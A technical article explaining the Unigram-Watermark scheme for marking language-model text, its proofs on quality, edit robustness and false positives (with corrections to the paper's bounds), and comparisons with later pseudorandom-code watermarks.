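# Unigram-Watermark, a text watermark with one fixed green list

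## How the watermark works

Unigram-Watermark marks the text that a language model writes so that the model's owner can later recognise it. The method makes a secret, random half of the model's vocabulary more likely at every step of the writing, and a detector counts how many words of a suspect text come from that half. *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (Zhao, Ananth and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method and proved that the mark survives a bounded number of edits. The four researchers, all at UC Santa Barbara, called it GPTWatermark in their first version, posted in June 2023, and at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML that year. The October 2023 version uses the present name. ICLR, another machine-learning conference, published the paper in 2024, and the code is public on GitHub.

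A watermark can be used to detect text from only one particular model, whereas some classifiers look for general signs of machine writing.

### From logits to a green list

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Its vocabulary typically holds 50,000 tokens or more. At each step the model takes in the prompt and everything written so far, and computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores ℓ into probabilities:

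$$p(v) = \frac{e^{\ell(v)}}{\sum_i e^{\ell(i)}}$$

The program then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. Each token's weight, before division by the total, is e raised to the power of its logit, so adding a constant δ to the logit multiplies that weight by e^δ (about 7.4 for δ = 2).

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a watermark that uses the previous token to choose which tokens to favor. Before generating each token, the program converts the previous one into a number with a fixed hash function and uses that number to seed a random number generator. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The program then adds δ to every green logit, leaves the red logits unchanged and samples the token. Because the split depends on the previous token, it generally changes from one position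 to the next. Anyone who knows the hash function and the generator can rebuild every split from the text alone and check each token against the list that applied to it. Someone writing without knowledge of the lists uses green tokens about as often as chance predicts, while the watermarked model uses them far more often.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues started with a stricter rule that banned red tokens outright. The ban damages predictable text. For example, "Obama" nearly always follows "Barack", but the rule excludes it whenever it is red. They replaced the ban with the added δ, which favors green tokens but still allows red ones.

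The number of preceding tokens that determine the list is the context width. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a width of 1 in their experiments and suggested 2 or 3 for a watermark whose lists should stay secret. Unigram-Watermark has a width of 0. Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder (2026), in *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings*, describe it as the limiting case of the Kirchenbauer scheme, which is accurate: the only thing that changes is that no earlier token has any say in the split. There is one green list, and it applies at every position of every text. (Zhao and colleagues count the current token too, so their K is 1 where the context width is 0. Hence "unigram".)

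### The two algorithms

To add the watermark:

1. The model's owner draws a secret random key.
2. The key determines a random split of the vocabulary. A share γ of the tokens, usually half, goes on the green list and the rest on the red list.
3. At every step of generation, the program adds δ, usually 2, to the logit of each green token.
4. Softmax and the random draw then go ahead as they would without a watermark.

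To detect it:

1. The detector rebuilds the green list from the key.
2. It counts the green tokens among the n tokens of the suspect text.
3. It computes the z-score:

$$z = \frac{\text{green count} - \gamma n}{\sqrt{n\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

4. If z exceeds a chosen threshold, it declares the text watermarked.

The term γn is the number of green tokens expected in a text written without regard to the list. The denominator is the standard deviation of that number if every token were drawn independently, an assumption that repeated words violate. The score z is therefore the number of standard deviations by which the green count exceeds the expected count. Detection requires neither the model nor the prompt, and its running time is proportional to the length of the text.

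Zhao and colleagues illustrate the first algorithm in their conference slides with the unfinished sentence "Santa Barbara has nice". The candidates for the next word are "weather" (logit 2.24), "beaches" (1.73), "eyes" (1.01) and "shoes" (−1.98). If these were the only four, softmax would give them probabilities of 52%, 31%, 15% and 1%. If "beaches" and "eyes" are green and the watermark adds 2 to each of their logits, "beaches" rises to 58% and "eyes" to 28%, while "shoes" falls to 0.2%. "Weather", originally the most likely word, falls to 13%, losing three quarters of its probability only because it isn't green. The combined probability of the two green words rises from 47% to 87%.

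With γ = 0.5, a 200-token text would have 100 green tokens on average by chance, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07. If the text has 178 green tokens, it has 78 more than expected, so the detector computes z = 78/7.07 = 11.03. Zhao and colleagues use a default threshold of 6, which a text of this length passes with at least 143 green tokens.

A count of 178 is about what the arithmetic of the first algorithm predicts. If green tokens hold a share g of the probability before the watermark, they hold

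$$\frac{g\,e^{\delta}}{g\,e^{\delta} + 1 - g}$$

after it. With g = 1/2 and δ = 2 this is e²/(e² + 1), about 88%, or 176 tokens in 200. Zhao and colleagues print a real text that comes out almost the same. They asked LLaMA-13B, an open model from Meta, whether it is possible to fail several times and succeed once, and the watermarked answer scored 11.085. The answer without a watermark scored −2.425, which corresponds to roughly 83 green tokens in 200.

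Most texts will probably score lower than this example, because the 88% applies when green and red tokens start with equal total probability, which isn't the case at many steps of real writing. Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the same γ and δ, but a context width of 1, with Meta's OPT-1.3B continuing news articles. They measured an average of 159.5 green tokens in 200, for a z-score of about 8.4.

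The watermark has little effect when the model is almost certain of the next token. Suppose the model gives "Obama" a probability of 99.9% after "Barack", and take the worst case, where "Obama" is red and every alternative is green. The alternatives' combined weight grows 7.4-fold, from 0.1% to 0.74%, and "Obama" keeps a probability of 99.3%. In general, a token with probability 1 − ε keeps a probability of at least 1 − εe^δ. This protects quality where a wrong word would be most obvious, but such steps contribute almost no evidence of the watermark. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a model told to write out the alphabet 200 times, which produces 5,200 letters with hardly any watermark.

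### What the watermark does to quality

Zhao and colleagues prove a limit on how far the watermark can move the model's probabilities at any single step. Let p be the original distribution over the next token and p̂ the watermarked one. For every prompt, every preceding text and every green list,

$$\max\{D_\alpha(\hat p\,\|\,p),\; D_\alpha(p\,\|\,\hat p)\} \le \min\{\delta,\; \alpha\delta^2/8\}$$

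Here D_α is the Rényi divergence of order α, a family of measures of how far apart two distributions P and Q lie:

$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q) = \frac{\ln \sum_x P(x)^{\alpha}\, Q(x)^{1-\alpha}}{\alpha-1}$$

The sum runs over every token x in the vocabulary. A higher order α gives more weight to the largest ratios between P and Q. As α goes to 1, the formula becomes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio, in nats. It measures how much evidence one token gives, on average, to an observer who knows both distributions. As α goes to infinity, the result depends only on the largest ratio.

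The δ part of the bound holds because the watermark multiplies each token's weight by either 1 or e^δ and the total weight by something in between, so no token's probability can rise or fall by more than a factor of e^δ. The αδ²/8 part uses the fact that the logarithm of the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities takes only two values, one for green and one for red, which are δ apart. Zhao and colleagues take the lemma for such cases from differential privacy, the theory of releasing statistics without exposing the people in the data.

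This guarantee is fairly weak at δ = 2. A token may become 7.4 times as likely, or its probability may fall by the same factor. The KL divergence is at most 0.5 nats per token. Under a related bound, δ/4, the probability of any given set of next tokens can shift by up to 50 percentage points. The watermark's actual effect can come close to these limits. When green and red tokens each start with half the total probability, the green share rises by 38 percentage points, and the KL divergence is 0.33 or 0.43 nats, depending on its direction. The conference slides call the original and watermarked models "indistinguishable", but that holds only in the graded sense used in cryptography, where δ is the amount of distinguishability allowed.

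The divergence also adds up over a text, so the KL bound for n tokens is nδ²/8. For the 200-token example, that is 100 nats, far more than an observer who knows both distributions needs to tell them apart. Some divergence is unavoidable, because the detector has to tell marked text from unmarked. But with a bound this large, the theorem gives little indication of whether readers would notice anything. It also gives no reason to prefer a fixed green list to a changing one, because it treats each step separately and holds for any green list.

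Text quality therefore has to be measured. Zhao and colleagues mostly used perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts a text, so a lower figure means more predictable text. They took two-sentence openings from OpenGen, a dataset built from Wikipedia articles, and had three models (GPT2-XL, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B) continue them with and without a watermark. They cropped the results to 200 tokens and scored them with GPT-3. They report no noticeable loss of quality and describe the perplexity of watermarked text as comparable even to that of human text, especially for LLaMA-7B, although the human text scored significantly lower overall.

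A side experiment by Zhao and colleagues gives a reason to distrust perplexity as a measure of text quality. On OpenGen, average perplexity was 18.37 at δ = 1, 19.42 at δ = 2 and 19.20 at δ = 10. On LFQA, a set of long answers to questions from Reddit, it fell from 18.63 at δ = 1 to 16.07 at δ = 10. At δ = 10 each green token's weight grows 22,000-fold, so the model has almost lost the use of half its vocabulary. If perplexity doesn't reflect that damage, it is unlikely to reflect the milder damage at δ = 2. They also note that beam search, a decoding method that searches for high-probability sequences, gives very low perplexity (1.83 with four beams on OpenGen) and tends to produce short texts with repeated words.

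Zhao and colleagues also collected human ratings, which are better evidence of quality. Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated 100 watermarked and 100 unwatermarked texts by LLaMA-7B, again from OpenGen. The workers didn't know which texts were watermarked, and each text got two ratings from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). The average was 3.660 without the watermark (standard deviation 0.655) and 3.665 with it (0.619), so a large loss of quality is unlikely. However, with so few texts, the study could easily have missed a true drop of about 0.15 points, and it covered only one small model and one kind of prompt.

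Later work is less favorable about watermarks in general. *SoK*, a review of watermarks for language models by Dang, Lai and colleagues (2025), concludes that the harm to a model's usefulness can be moderate to significant, depending on the watermark and the model, and that watermarks aren't ready for deployment. *Look It Up* (2026) tests a different watermark that also adds a bias to the logits. On 200-token OpenGen texts by Llama 2 7B, about 7,000 with the watermark and 7,000 without, the watermark raised median perplexity from 4.22 to 9.58. The paper treats a rise as expected, since the bias is meant to push the model away from its most probable tokens. It also calls perplexity unreliable for short texts and reports it only because researchers in the field are used to seeing it. Because that caveat also applies to the favorable perplexity results, the crowd ratings are the main support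 for the claim that quality doesn't suffer.

### Why the list never changes

Zhao and colleagues chose a fixed list for robustness, which they consider the "single most important feature" of a watermark in practice. Their quality results did not require a fixed list. When the previous token determines the list, replacing one token can spoil the evidence from both that token and the next, which the detector now checks against the wrong list. With a fixed list, the replacement affects only the evidence from the replaced token. Based on their edit theorem, they claim that a fixed list is twice as robust.

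Kirchenbauer and colleagues did not consider a context width of 0. Zhao and colleagues say the reason is obvious: the scheme is so simple that someone who sees enough of its output may learn to guess the green list. Wider contexts have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Schäfer and colleagues likewise describe the method as highly robust but vulnerable to reverse-engineering.

Zhao and colleagues reply that an attacker without access to the original model could find it surprisingly hard to mount a useful attack, and that the owner can replace the list from time to time. But detecting text written under an old list requires the old key, so the detector has to try every key that might apply, and each extra try adds another chance of a false alarm. Kirchenbauer and colleagues, who proposed rotating among several keys for their own scheme, point out that the detector must then correct for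 the number of tests, which slightly reduces its statistical power.

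## Edit robustness: what is proved and what was measured

Someone who wants to hide where a watermarked text came from can keep editing it until the detector no longer flags it. Zhao and colleagues set out to prove how much editing that takes. They measure it by edit distance, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another.

### The definition and the theorem

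Their security definition concerns an editor who receives a watermarked text y that the detector recognises, and who hands back an altered text u. A scheme meets the definition with radius η and failure probability ε if, for any prompt and any editor,

$$P\left[\text{Detect}(u)=1 \;\text{ or }\; \text{ED}(y,u)\ge\eta \;\middle|\; \text{Detect}(y)=1\right] \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

where ED is the edit distance. In other words, an editor who makes fewer than η edits almost never escapes detection. The radius may depend on the text and the key, so a strongly marked text can have a larger one. The editor may have any side information and unlimited computing power, which includes knowing the green list.

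The theorem for Unigram-Watermark covers a text of n tokens after η edits, with η smaller than n:

$$z_y - z_u \;\le\; \eta\cdot\max\left\{\frac{1+\gamma/2}{\sqrt n},\; \frac{1-\gamma/2}{\sqrt{n-\eta}}\right\}$$

At γ = 0.5 the second term matters only if the editor changes more than 64% of the tokens, so the loss is normally 1.25η/√n.

The proof is mostly counting. Replacing a green token with a red one, or deleting a green token, lowers the green count by one. Inserting a red token leaves the count unchanged but lengthens the text, which raises the number of green tokens expected by chance. So η edits can lower the green count by at most η and change the length by at most η. Zhao and colleagues put the worst combinations of these changes into the formula for the score. Nothing in the argument is random, so ε is zero.

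With a context width of 1, as in the Kirchenbauer scheme, replacing a token can also change the green list for the next token, so a single edit can lower the green count by two. Zhao and colleagues therefore prove the same bound for that scheme with 2 ± γ/2 in place of 1 ± γ/2. With a context width of k, one edit can affect k + 1 tokens.

This is the basis for the paper's claim that the fixed list is "twice as robust". At γ = 0.5, the ratio of the two printed bounds is 2.25/1.25 = 1.8. It is below 2 because both bounds include the same γ/2 term, which comes from the change in length.

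### A missing factor

The theorem as printed is false, but a constant factor fixes it. The 200-token text in the worked example has 178 green tokens and a z-score of 11.03. If an editor replaces 36 green tokens with red ones, 142 green tokens remain and the z-score falls to 42/7.07 = 5.94. The theorem's lower bound is 11.03 − 1.25 × 36/√200 = 7.85.

The error is in the step from green counts to scores. The proof treats (x − γm)/√m as the z-score, where x is the number of green tokens and m is the length, but the z-score's denominator also includes √(γ(1−γ)). At γ = 0.5 that factor is one half, so every loss is twice as large as the theorem allows. The proof also leaves out a term when it differentiates the function with respect to length. The ICLR version by Zhao and colleagues has the same theorem and proof.

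For the example text and a threshold of 6, the printed bound would guarantee detection after any 56 edits, but with the factor restored, it guarantees detection after any 28.

That corrected figure is too pessimistic, because the proof's worst case has every edit both remove a green token and lengthen the text, which no single edit can do. The most damaging edit is to replace a green token with a red one. Counting directly gives a simpler bound, valid as long as its right-hand side is positive:

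$$z_u \ge z_y - \frac{\eta}{\sqrt{n\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

By this count, the example text is still detected after any 35 edits (its score is then at least 6.08), but 36 well-chosen edits can prevent detection. At a context width of 1, a text with the same starting score is still detected after any 17 edits. "Twice as robust" is therefore about right for the worst case, although neither printed bound is accurate.

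A corollary converts the theorem into a radius for the security definition, but the inequality in its condition is probably reversed. The derivation needs the number of edits to be small enough for the second term to drop out. As printed, the corollary applies only if the score exceeds the threshold by at least γ√n/(1 + γ/2), which is 5.66 here. The example's score exceeds the threshold by 5.03, so the corollary gives this text a radius of zero.

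The more important claim, that the number of tolerable edits grows in proportion to the length of the text, still holds after the correction. The surplus of green tokens grows with n, while the surplus needed to pass the threshold grows only with √n. If 89% of tokens are green, as in the example, the detector tolerates any 8 edits in 100 tokens, 35 in 200 and 295 in 1,000. The tolerable share approaches 39% for very long texts. These figures depend on the text being strongly marked. A 200-token text with 160 green tokens, close to the average that Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured for their scheme, tolerates only 17 edits.

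### Edits by someone who doesn't know the list

These figures all assume an editor who changes exactly the right tokens. An editor without the list will often replace red tokens, or replace green tokens with other green ones, and so needs many more edits.

Suppose an editor replaces a random share r of the tokens with words chosen without regard to the green list. Under a fixed list, the expected surplus of green tokens is multiplied by 1 − r, since only the untouched tokens still carry evidence. At a context width of 1, a token carries evidence only if both it and its predecessor are untouched, so the factor is (1 − r)². Replacing 30% of the tokens lowers an initial score of 11.03 to about 7.7 under the fixed list and about 5.4 at a context width of 1. At a threshold of 6, the detector would usually catch the fixed-list text and usually miss the other. The expected score falls to 6 when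 about 46% of the tokens are replaced under the fixed list, or about 26% at a context width of 1.

Reordering the tokens doesn't change the score under a fixed list, because the detector only counts green tokens. With a context width of 1, the previous token determines the green list, so every token that gets a new predecessor also gets a new list.

The same difference matters when a user tries to evade detection through the prompt, by asking the model for an essay with an emoji after every word and then deleting the emojis. With a context width of 1, each emoji determined the green list for the next word. Once the emojis are deleted, the detector computes each list from the preceding word instead, so the evidence of the watermark is lost. With a fixed list, the remaining words are as green as they would have been without the emojis.

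Emojis cause trouble if the user leaves them in, because half the text is then a single repeated token that is either green or red. Zhao and colleagues propose a second detector for this case, called Unique, which counts each distinct token once, so all the emojis count as one extra token. They also consider a user who asks for a different vocabulary item after each word. These insertions only lower the score. For example, 100 tokens of which 89 are green score 7.8 alone, and about 5.5 when mixed with another 100 tokens, half of them green.

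One prompt trick defeats the fixed list too. The user gives the model a codebook, such as "output the next token in the vocabulary instead of the one you mean", and decodes the result. Zhao and colleagues see no real risk in this, because writing in code would probably ruin the quality of the text. That argument was about the models of 2023, and it weakens as models get better at following unusual instructions. Zhao and colleagues reasoned through all of these prompt tricks but reported no experiments on them.

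### Tests with edited text

Zhao and colleagues did run experiments on ordinary edits. They took watermarked text by LLaMA-7B and replaced words with synonyms, deleted words at random or swapped words at random, at rates of 10%, 30% and 50%. They report the results as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen watermarked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unwatermarked one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). These are the figures for LFQA, the set of questions from Reddit:

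| Edit | Fixed list, at 10% / 30% / 50% | Context width 1, at 10% / 30% / 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym replacement | 0.900 / 0.850 / 0.803 | 0.886 / 0.821 / 0.770 |
| Random deletion | 0.966 / 0.963 / 0.970 | 0.931 / 0.896 / 0.841 |
| Random swapping | 0.966 / 0.975 / 0.978 | 0.881 / 0.738 / 0.702 |

The fixed list does better in every cell, and the pattern across the rows roughly matches the theory. Swapping barely affects the fixed list but badly damages the scheme with a context width of 1. For synonyms, the fixed list's advantage is small, between 0.014 and 0.033, though it is somewhat larger on OpenGen, the Wikipedia-based set, at between 0.027 and 0.072.

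The absolute AUC levels are harder to explain. With no edits, both schemes detected every watermarked text at a 1% false positive rate, which implies an AUC of at least 0.99. Swapping words shouldn't lower the fixed list's score, yet the AUC is 0.966 at the lowest swap rate. Replacing 10% of the tokens should lower a score of 11 to about 10, still far above the normal range for unwatermarked text, yet the AUC is 0.900. That is lower than the 0.949 measured after ChatGPT fully rewrote the LFQA texts. The editing procedure seems to have damaged the texts more than the nominal rates suggest. Part of the damage may come from tokenisation, since moving or changing a word can alter how the software splits the text into tokens. The ranking of the two schemes is probably more reliable than the levels.

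### Paraphrase

A paraphrase can change most of the tokens in a text and keep its meaning, so a guarantee that covers only a limited number of edits gives little protection against it. Zhao and colleagues list paraphrasing in their abstract among the changes the method provably withstands, but they are more accurate in their appendix, where they write that "we made no theoretical claim about paraphrasing." Their evidence on paraphrasing is only experimental.

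Four tools rewrote watermarked text from LLaMA-7B, generated with δ = 2 and γ = 0.5. One was ChatGPT, with prompts such as "Rewrite the following paragraph:". Two were versions of DIPPER, a paraphrasing model, and the second version produces more varied output. The fourth was BART, a smaller model trained to summarise news articles. The table gives the true positive rate, which is the share of watermarked texts the detector still caught when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 1% of unwatermarked texts.

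| Rewritten by | OpenGen: fixed list | OpenGen: context width 1 | LFQA: fixed list | LFQA: context width 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.866 | 0.565 | 0.442 | 0.327 |
| DIPPER-1 | 0.729 | 0.386 | 0.639 | 0.372 |
| DIPPER-2 | 0.777 | 0.490 | 0.693 | 0.432 |
| BART | 0.590 | 0.342 | 0.656 | 0.457 |

The fixed list does better in all eight comparisons, most by a wide margin. This is likely because a paraphrase keeps many of the original words (names, technical terms, "the" and "of") but fewer of the original word pairs, which a watermark with a context width of 1 depends on.

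Still, some of these results show only limited robustness. After ChatGPT rewrote the LFQA answers, the detector missed more than half of them at a threshold that flags 1% of unwatermarked texts. That threshold is probably lower than the default of 6, at which Zhao and colleagues saw no false positives, so the detector would likely miss more at the default. They also report that detection stays above 85% with a false positive rate of 10%, but few people would accept a detector that wrongly flags one in ten unwatermarked texts.

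The results also vary a lot between models. With LLaMA-13B, the true positive rate after a ChatGPT rewrite was 0.783 on OpenGen and 0.854 on LFQA, compared with 0.866 and 0.442 for the 7B model. LLaMA-65B, which Zhao and colleagues tested on only 100 texts, had rates of 0.831 and 0.697. It's unclear why the LFQA rate nearly doubles from the 7B model to the 13B. They used a different key for each model in their main experiments, so some of the variation may come from the green lists rather than the models.

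The Unique detector did worse than the ordinary one in all four cases. Its true positive rates after the ChatGPT rewrite were 0.679 and 0.773 for LLaMA-13B, and 0.783 and 0.682 for LLaMA-65B. Zhao and colleagues describe it as having improved robustness, which may be true for inserted emojis but conflicts with these paraphrase results.

The watermark's developers produced all of these results in 2023, using that year's paraphrasing tools. A paraphraser that reuses fewer of the original words would presumably remove more of the watermark.

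### Later watermarks with proofs for edits

Later theoretical work has mostly aimed for both robustness and undetectability. A watermark is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell the watermarked model from the original, however many texts it requests. Undetectability also rules out any loss of quality that an efficient test could notice, since such a loss would reveal the watermark. Unigram-Watermark can't be undetectable, because its fixed green list makes the same words more frequent in every text.

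The main tool is the pseudorandom code, an error-correcting code whose encoded strings look like random noise to anyone without the key. An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can recover it after some symbols have changed. A language model uses random numbers to choose its tokens, so the program can supply an encoded string in their place. The detector reads a damaged copy of the string back from the text and checks whether it decodes.

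*Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) used the codes it introduced to build the first undetectable watermark that tolerates a constant rate of errors. But the errors had to be random substitutions and deletions, whereas the theorem for Unigram-Watermark covers edits that an opponent chooses.

*Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* (Golowich and Moitra, 2024) extended the guarantee to a constant fraction of insertions, deletions and substitutions chosen by an opponent. Insertions and deletions are difficult for ordinary codes because they shift every later symbol. Golowich and Moitra avoid this problem by using each symbol to represent a position in a hidden binary string. The decoder writes a 1 at every position represented in a block and a 0 everywhere else, so the order of the symbols within the block does not matter. One insertion or deletion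 then changes at most one bit, and one substitution changes at most two. The fixed green list also gets its robustness from ignoring order.

Their scheme is the first to combine undetectability with provable robustness to a constant fraction of arbitrary edits. They present it as the first with that robustness at all, but Zhao and colleagues had already proved that Unigram-Watermark tolerates a number of edits that grows linearly with text length, if the text is strongly marked.

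The construction by Golowich and Moitra places unrealistic requirements on the text. Their theorem has a parameter α, and the text must have somewhat more than 6α of the maximum possible entropy (roughly, the unpredictability of each token). The share of edits the watermark tolerates is proportional to α². The vocabulary must contain at least (8/α)^(2/α) tokens, and in fact far more, because the formula also includes the code's alphabet size. For α = 0.1, the vocabulary needs over 10^38 tokens and the text needs more than 60% of the maximum entropy. They suggest treating runs of consecutive tokens as single symbols to get a larger vocabulary, but then one edited token spoils a whole run.

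In *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles*, Christ, Golowich and colleagues (2025) removed the need for a huge vocabulary. They point out that realistic text has only about one bit of entropy per word, and their watermark works at any constant entropy per token. It tolerates a constant rate of edits even if the editor knows the detection key. The fixed list's bound also holds against such an editor, but no earlier undetectable scheme had this property.

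The edit rate covered by the guarantee may be tiny, though. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it scales with the seventh power of the entropy per token, so halving the entropy divides it by about 128. Undetectability also depends on a new, unproved assumption called the permuted codes conjecture. Under this conjecture, strings from a suitable known code look random after someone secretly shuffles their positions, secretly relabels their symbols and adds random noise. Christ and colleagues show that the conjecture follows from an earlier one in cryptography, and that it fails in general if the shuffling, relabeling or noise is left out.

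*High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from the assumptions behind the original codes, including that secret bits are hard to recover from noisy sums of them. It uses a known random mapping under which two strings that differ by k edits become, with reasonable probability, strings that differ in about k² places. A code that handles substitutions can then deal with those differences. This gives the first edit-robust code over a binary alphabet with a public encoding key, so anyone can write the mark, but detecting it takes the secret key. The number of edits that the binary code tolerates grows more slowly than the text, so the tolerable share falls towards zero as the text gets longer, whereas for a well-marked text under a fixed green list it rises.

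These results hold for sufficiently long texts and sufficiently large security parameters, and they don't include specific figures such as 35 edits in 200 tokens. For a short text from an ordinary model, the corrected bound for Unigram-Watermark is a more informative guarantee, and it needs no cryptographic assumption. No proof can cover every way of removing a watermark because, as Christ and colleagues note, a capable enough opponent can write an unwatermarked answer.

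## False alarms and missed texts

A watermark that survives editing is of little use if the detector also flags text that the watermarked model never wrote. In Theorem 3.3, Zhao and colleagues prove a limit on these false positives for any text whose author, human or machine, wrote without regard to the green list.

### The proved limit on false positives

Take one text of n tokens and draw a green list at random. With probability at least 1 − α, the z-score of the text satisfies

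$$z \le \sqrt{\frac{64\,V\ln(9/\alpha)}{1-\gamma}} + \frac{16\,C_{\max}\ln(9/\alpha)}{\sqrt{n\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

V and C_max measure repetition. If token i occurs c_i times in the text, then

$$C_{\max} = \max_i c_i, \qquad V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i c_i^2$$

C_max is the number of times the most frequent token occurs in the text. V is the average, over all positions in the text, of the number of times the token at that position occurs in the whole text. Both equal 1 if no token repeats.

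Repetition can cause false positives because every copy of a token has the same color. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a model told to repeat "Goal" a hundred thousand times like a soccer commentator. Either every token in the result is green or none is, so with γ = 0.5, half of all possible green lists give this text the highest possible score. V and C_max both equal n here, and there is no useful limit on false positives.

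The theorem is also too weak for ordinary lengths of text. In the best case for 200 tokens, where all are different, with γ = 0.5 and α = 1%, the first term is 29.5 and the second 15.4, so the proved threshold is about 45. But at γ = 0.5 a z-score can't exceed √n, which is 14.1 here, so no text of this length could count as watermarked. Even an entirely green text would need about 1,270 distinct tokens to reach the threshold. A corollary for texts without repeats gives a threshold of about 30 and a minimum of 900 tokens, but it seems to omit a factor of 16 that the underlying lemma requires in the second term.

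The constants are to blame here, and the approach itself is sound. Hoeffding's inequality, a textbook bound on sums of random draws, gives a threshold of

$$\sqrt{2V\ln(1/\alpha)}$$

at γ = 0.5. That is 3.03 for a 1% error if all tokens differ, at any length. By this bound, the default threshold of 6 keeps the error below 1% for any text with V under 3.9.

### The thresholds in use

Zhao and colleagues chose the threshold of 6 by looking at the scores of marked and unmarked texts. If tokens were independent, about one unwatermarked text in a billion would exceed it. Repetition makes false alarms more common, because the standard deviation of the score over random green lists is about √V. For example, a 200-token text might contain two tokens ten times each, ten tokens four times each and 140 tokens once. Then V is 2.5, the standard deviation is 1.58, and the score exceeds 6 for about one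 list in 13,000.

The Unique detector, which counts each distinct token once, removes this effect. For a text with m distinct tokens from a vocabulary of N, Zhao and colleagues set its threshold at

$$\tau = \sqrt{1-\frac{m-1}{N-1}}\;\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For a 1% error, Φ⁻¹ is 2.33. The square root corrects for the fact that the green list can't contain the same token twice, and it hardly matters when m is in the hundreds and N in the tens of thousands.

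Counting repeats once makes a large difference in practice. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023) tested green-list detectors with ten keys on 100,000 Wikipedia texts of 256 tokens each. With the usual z-score, the false positive rate was far above the nominal rate at every context width tested. One unwatermarked article full of line breaks got a p-value (the probability of so high a score by chance) of 10⁻²¹. After the researchers switched to an exact binomial test and counted each combination of context and token only once, the rates matched the theory, except at a context width of 0, where they were still slightly higher than predicted.

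### One key for every text

A related and more serious problem is that the α in the theorem is the share of random green lists that would raise a false alarm on one given text. A deployed detector uses one list for all texts, so its users need to know the share of texts that list wrongly flags. The two rates are equal when averaged over all lists, but they can be far apart for a single list because ordinary texts have so many words in common. If the key happens to make many of those words green, nearly every text scores too high.

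Suppose every unwatermarked text has 120 distinct tokens, of which 40 (such as "the", "of" and the comma) appear in nearly all texts. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%, the Unique detector flags a text with 73 or more green tokens. A typical key makes 20 of the 40 common tokens green. If a key makes 26 of them green instead, the average text has 66 green tokens rather than 60, and only the other 80 tokens vary from text to text. About 7.3% of unwatermarked texts then reach 73, rather than the nominal 1%.

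About one key in 25 makes at least 26 of the 40 green. About one in 120 makes at least 28 green, and the false positive rate is then at least 15%. Keys that make few of them green, such as 14, almost never cause a false alarm, and they keep the average rate across keys at 1%.

The bias of the ordinary detector, which counts every repeat, also grows with the length of the text. Suppose "the" and the comma each make up 5% of English tokens, both are green, and the rest of the text is half green. The green share is then 55%. That adds 1.4 to the average score of a 200-token text but 6.3 to that of a 4,000-token text, so the average unwatermarked text of 4,000 tokens would exceed the threshold of 6. Common words recur at the same rate throughout long texts in a natural language, so V grows in proportion to length. Such texts therefore aren't "sufficiently diverse", the condition under which Zhao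 and colleagues describe the score of unwatermarked text as roughly constant.

A context width of 1 mostly avoids the problem, because "the" is then green after some words and red after others, so the biases largely cancel.

### Tests across many keys

The best measurement of this effect comes from work on diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps, in any order. When the model chooses a token, the position before it may still be blank, which makes it impossible to compute a green list that depends on the previous token. A fixed list does not depend on context, so it works without any change.

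Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models*, ran the detectors with 100 different keys on 10,000 unwatermarked news texts of 200 tokens each. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%, the Unigram-Watermark detector flagged 17.0% of the texts with its worst key. The detector for their own scheme, also with its worst key, flagged 1.7% at a context width of 1 and 1.1% when two preceding tokens set the list. Neither repetition nor a poor approximation can explain the Unigram-Watermark result, because they counted each distinct token once and used the exact distribution for a random list.

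The 17.0% figure may be unreliable. Gloaguen and colleagues also report that the rate for Unigram-Watermark had a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points across keys. If the average rate is 1%, as theory predicts, a single key at 17% among 100 would by itself produce a standard deviation of 1.6 points. So one of the two figures is probably wrong, or the average was much higher than 1%. They were also comparing a rival method with their own. Still, the illustration with 40 common tokens suggests a rate of about 15% for the worst key, and their plot shows that rates at the 1% setting differ between keys by orders of magnitude.

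Gloaguen and colleagues also weaken the case for a fixed list in diffusion models. When the preceding token is not yet in place, their method averages over the tokens that might fill the blank, weighted by the model's probabilities. It also favors tokens that would make their neighbors green. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 99% of watermarked texts by each of two open diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. The simpler way to keep a context width of 1, marking only tokens whose predecessor is already in place, caught 63% and 49%. On LLaDA-8B, their method also detected more texts than Unigram-Watermark (with γ = 0.25) at the same perplexity, most clearly when the watermarks were weak.

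Zhao and colleagues, however, saw no false positives at a threshold of 6 for any of three models on two datasets. Each test used about 500 texts, so the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%. They also scored essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English test, because general classifiers of machine writing often flag such essays by mistake. All scored well below 6, though the essays came to only 12,000 tokens in total. The detector has a real advantage over those classifiers here because it doesn't respond to plain or awkward style as such.

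Both results are consistent with the 17%, because a threshold of 6 is far stricter than a nominal rate of 1%. In the illustration, a score of 6 requires 93 green tokens out of 120. Even under a key that makes 28 of the 40 common tokens green, the average text has 68 green tokens, and 93 is more than five standard deviations above that. A high threshold can therefore prevent false alarms under a bad key if the text is short or the detector ignores repeats. It does not protect the ordinary detector in this way on long texts, but Zhao and colleagues cropped theirs to 200 tokens.

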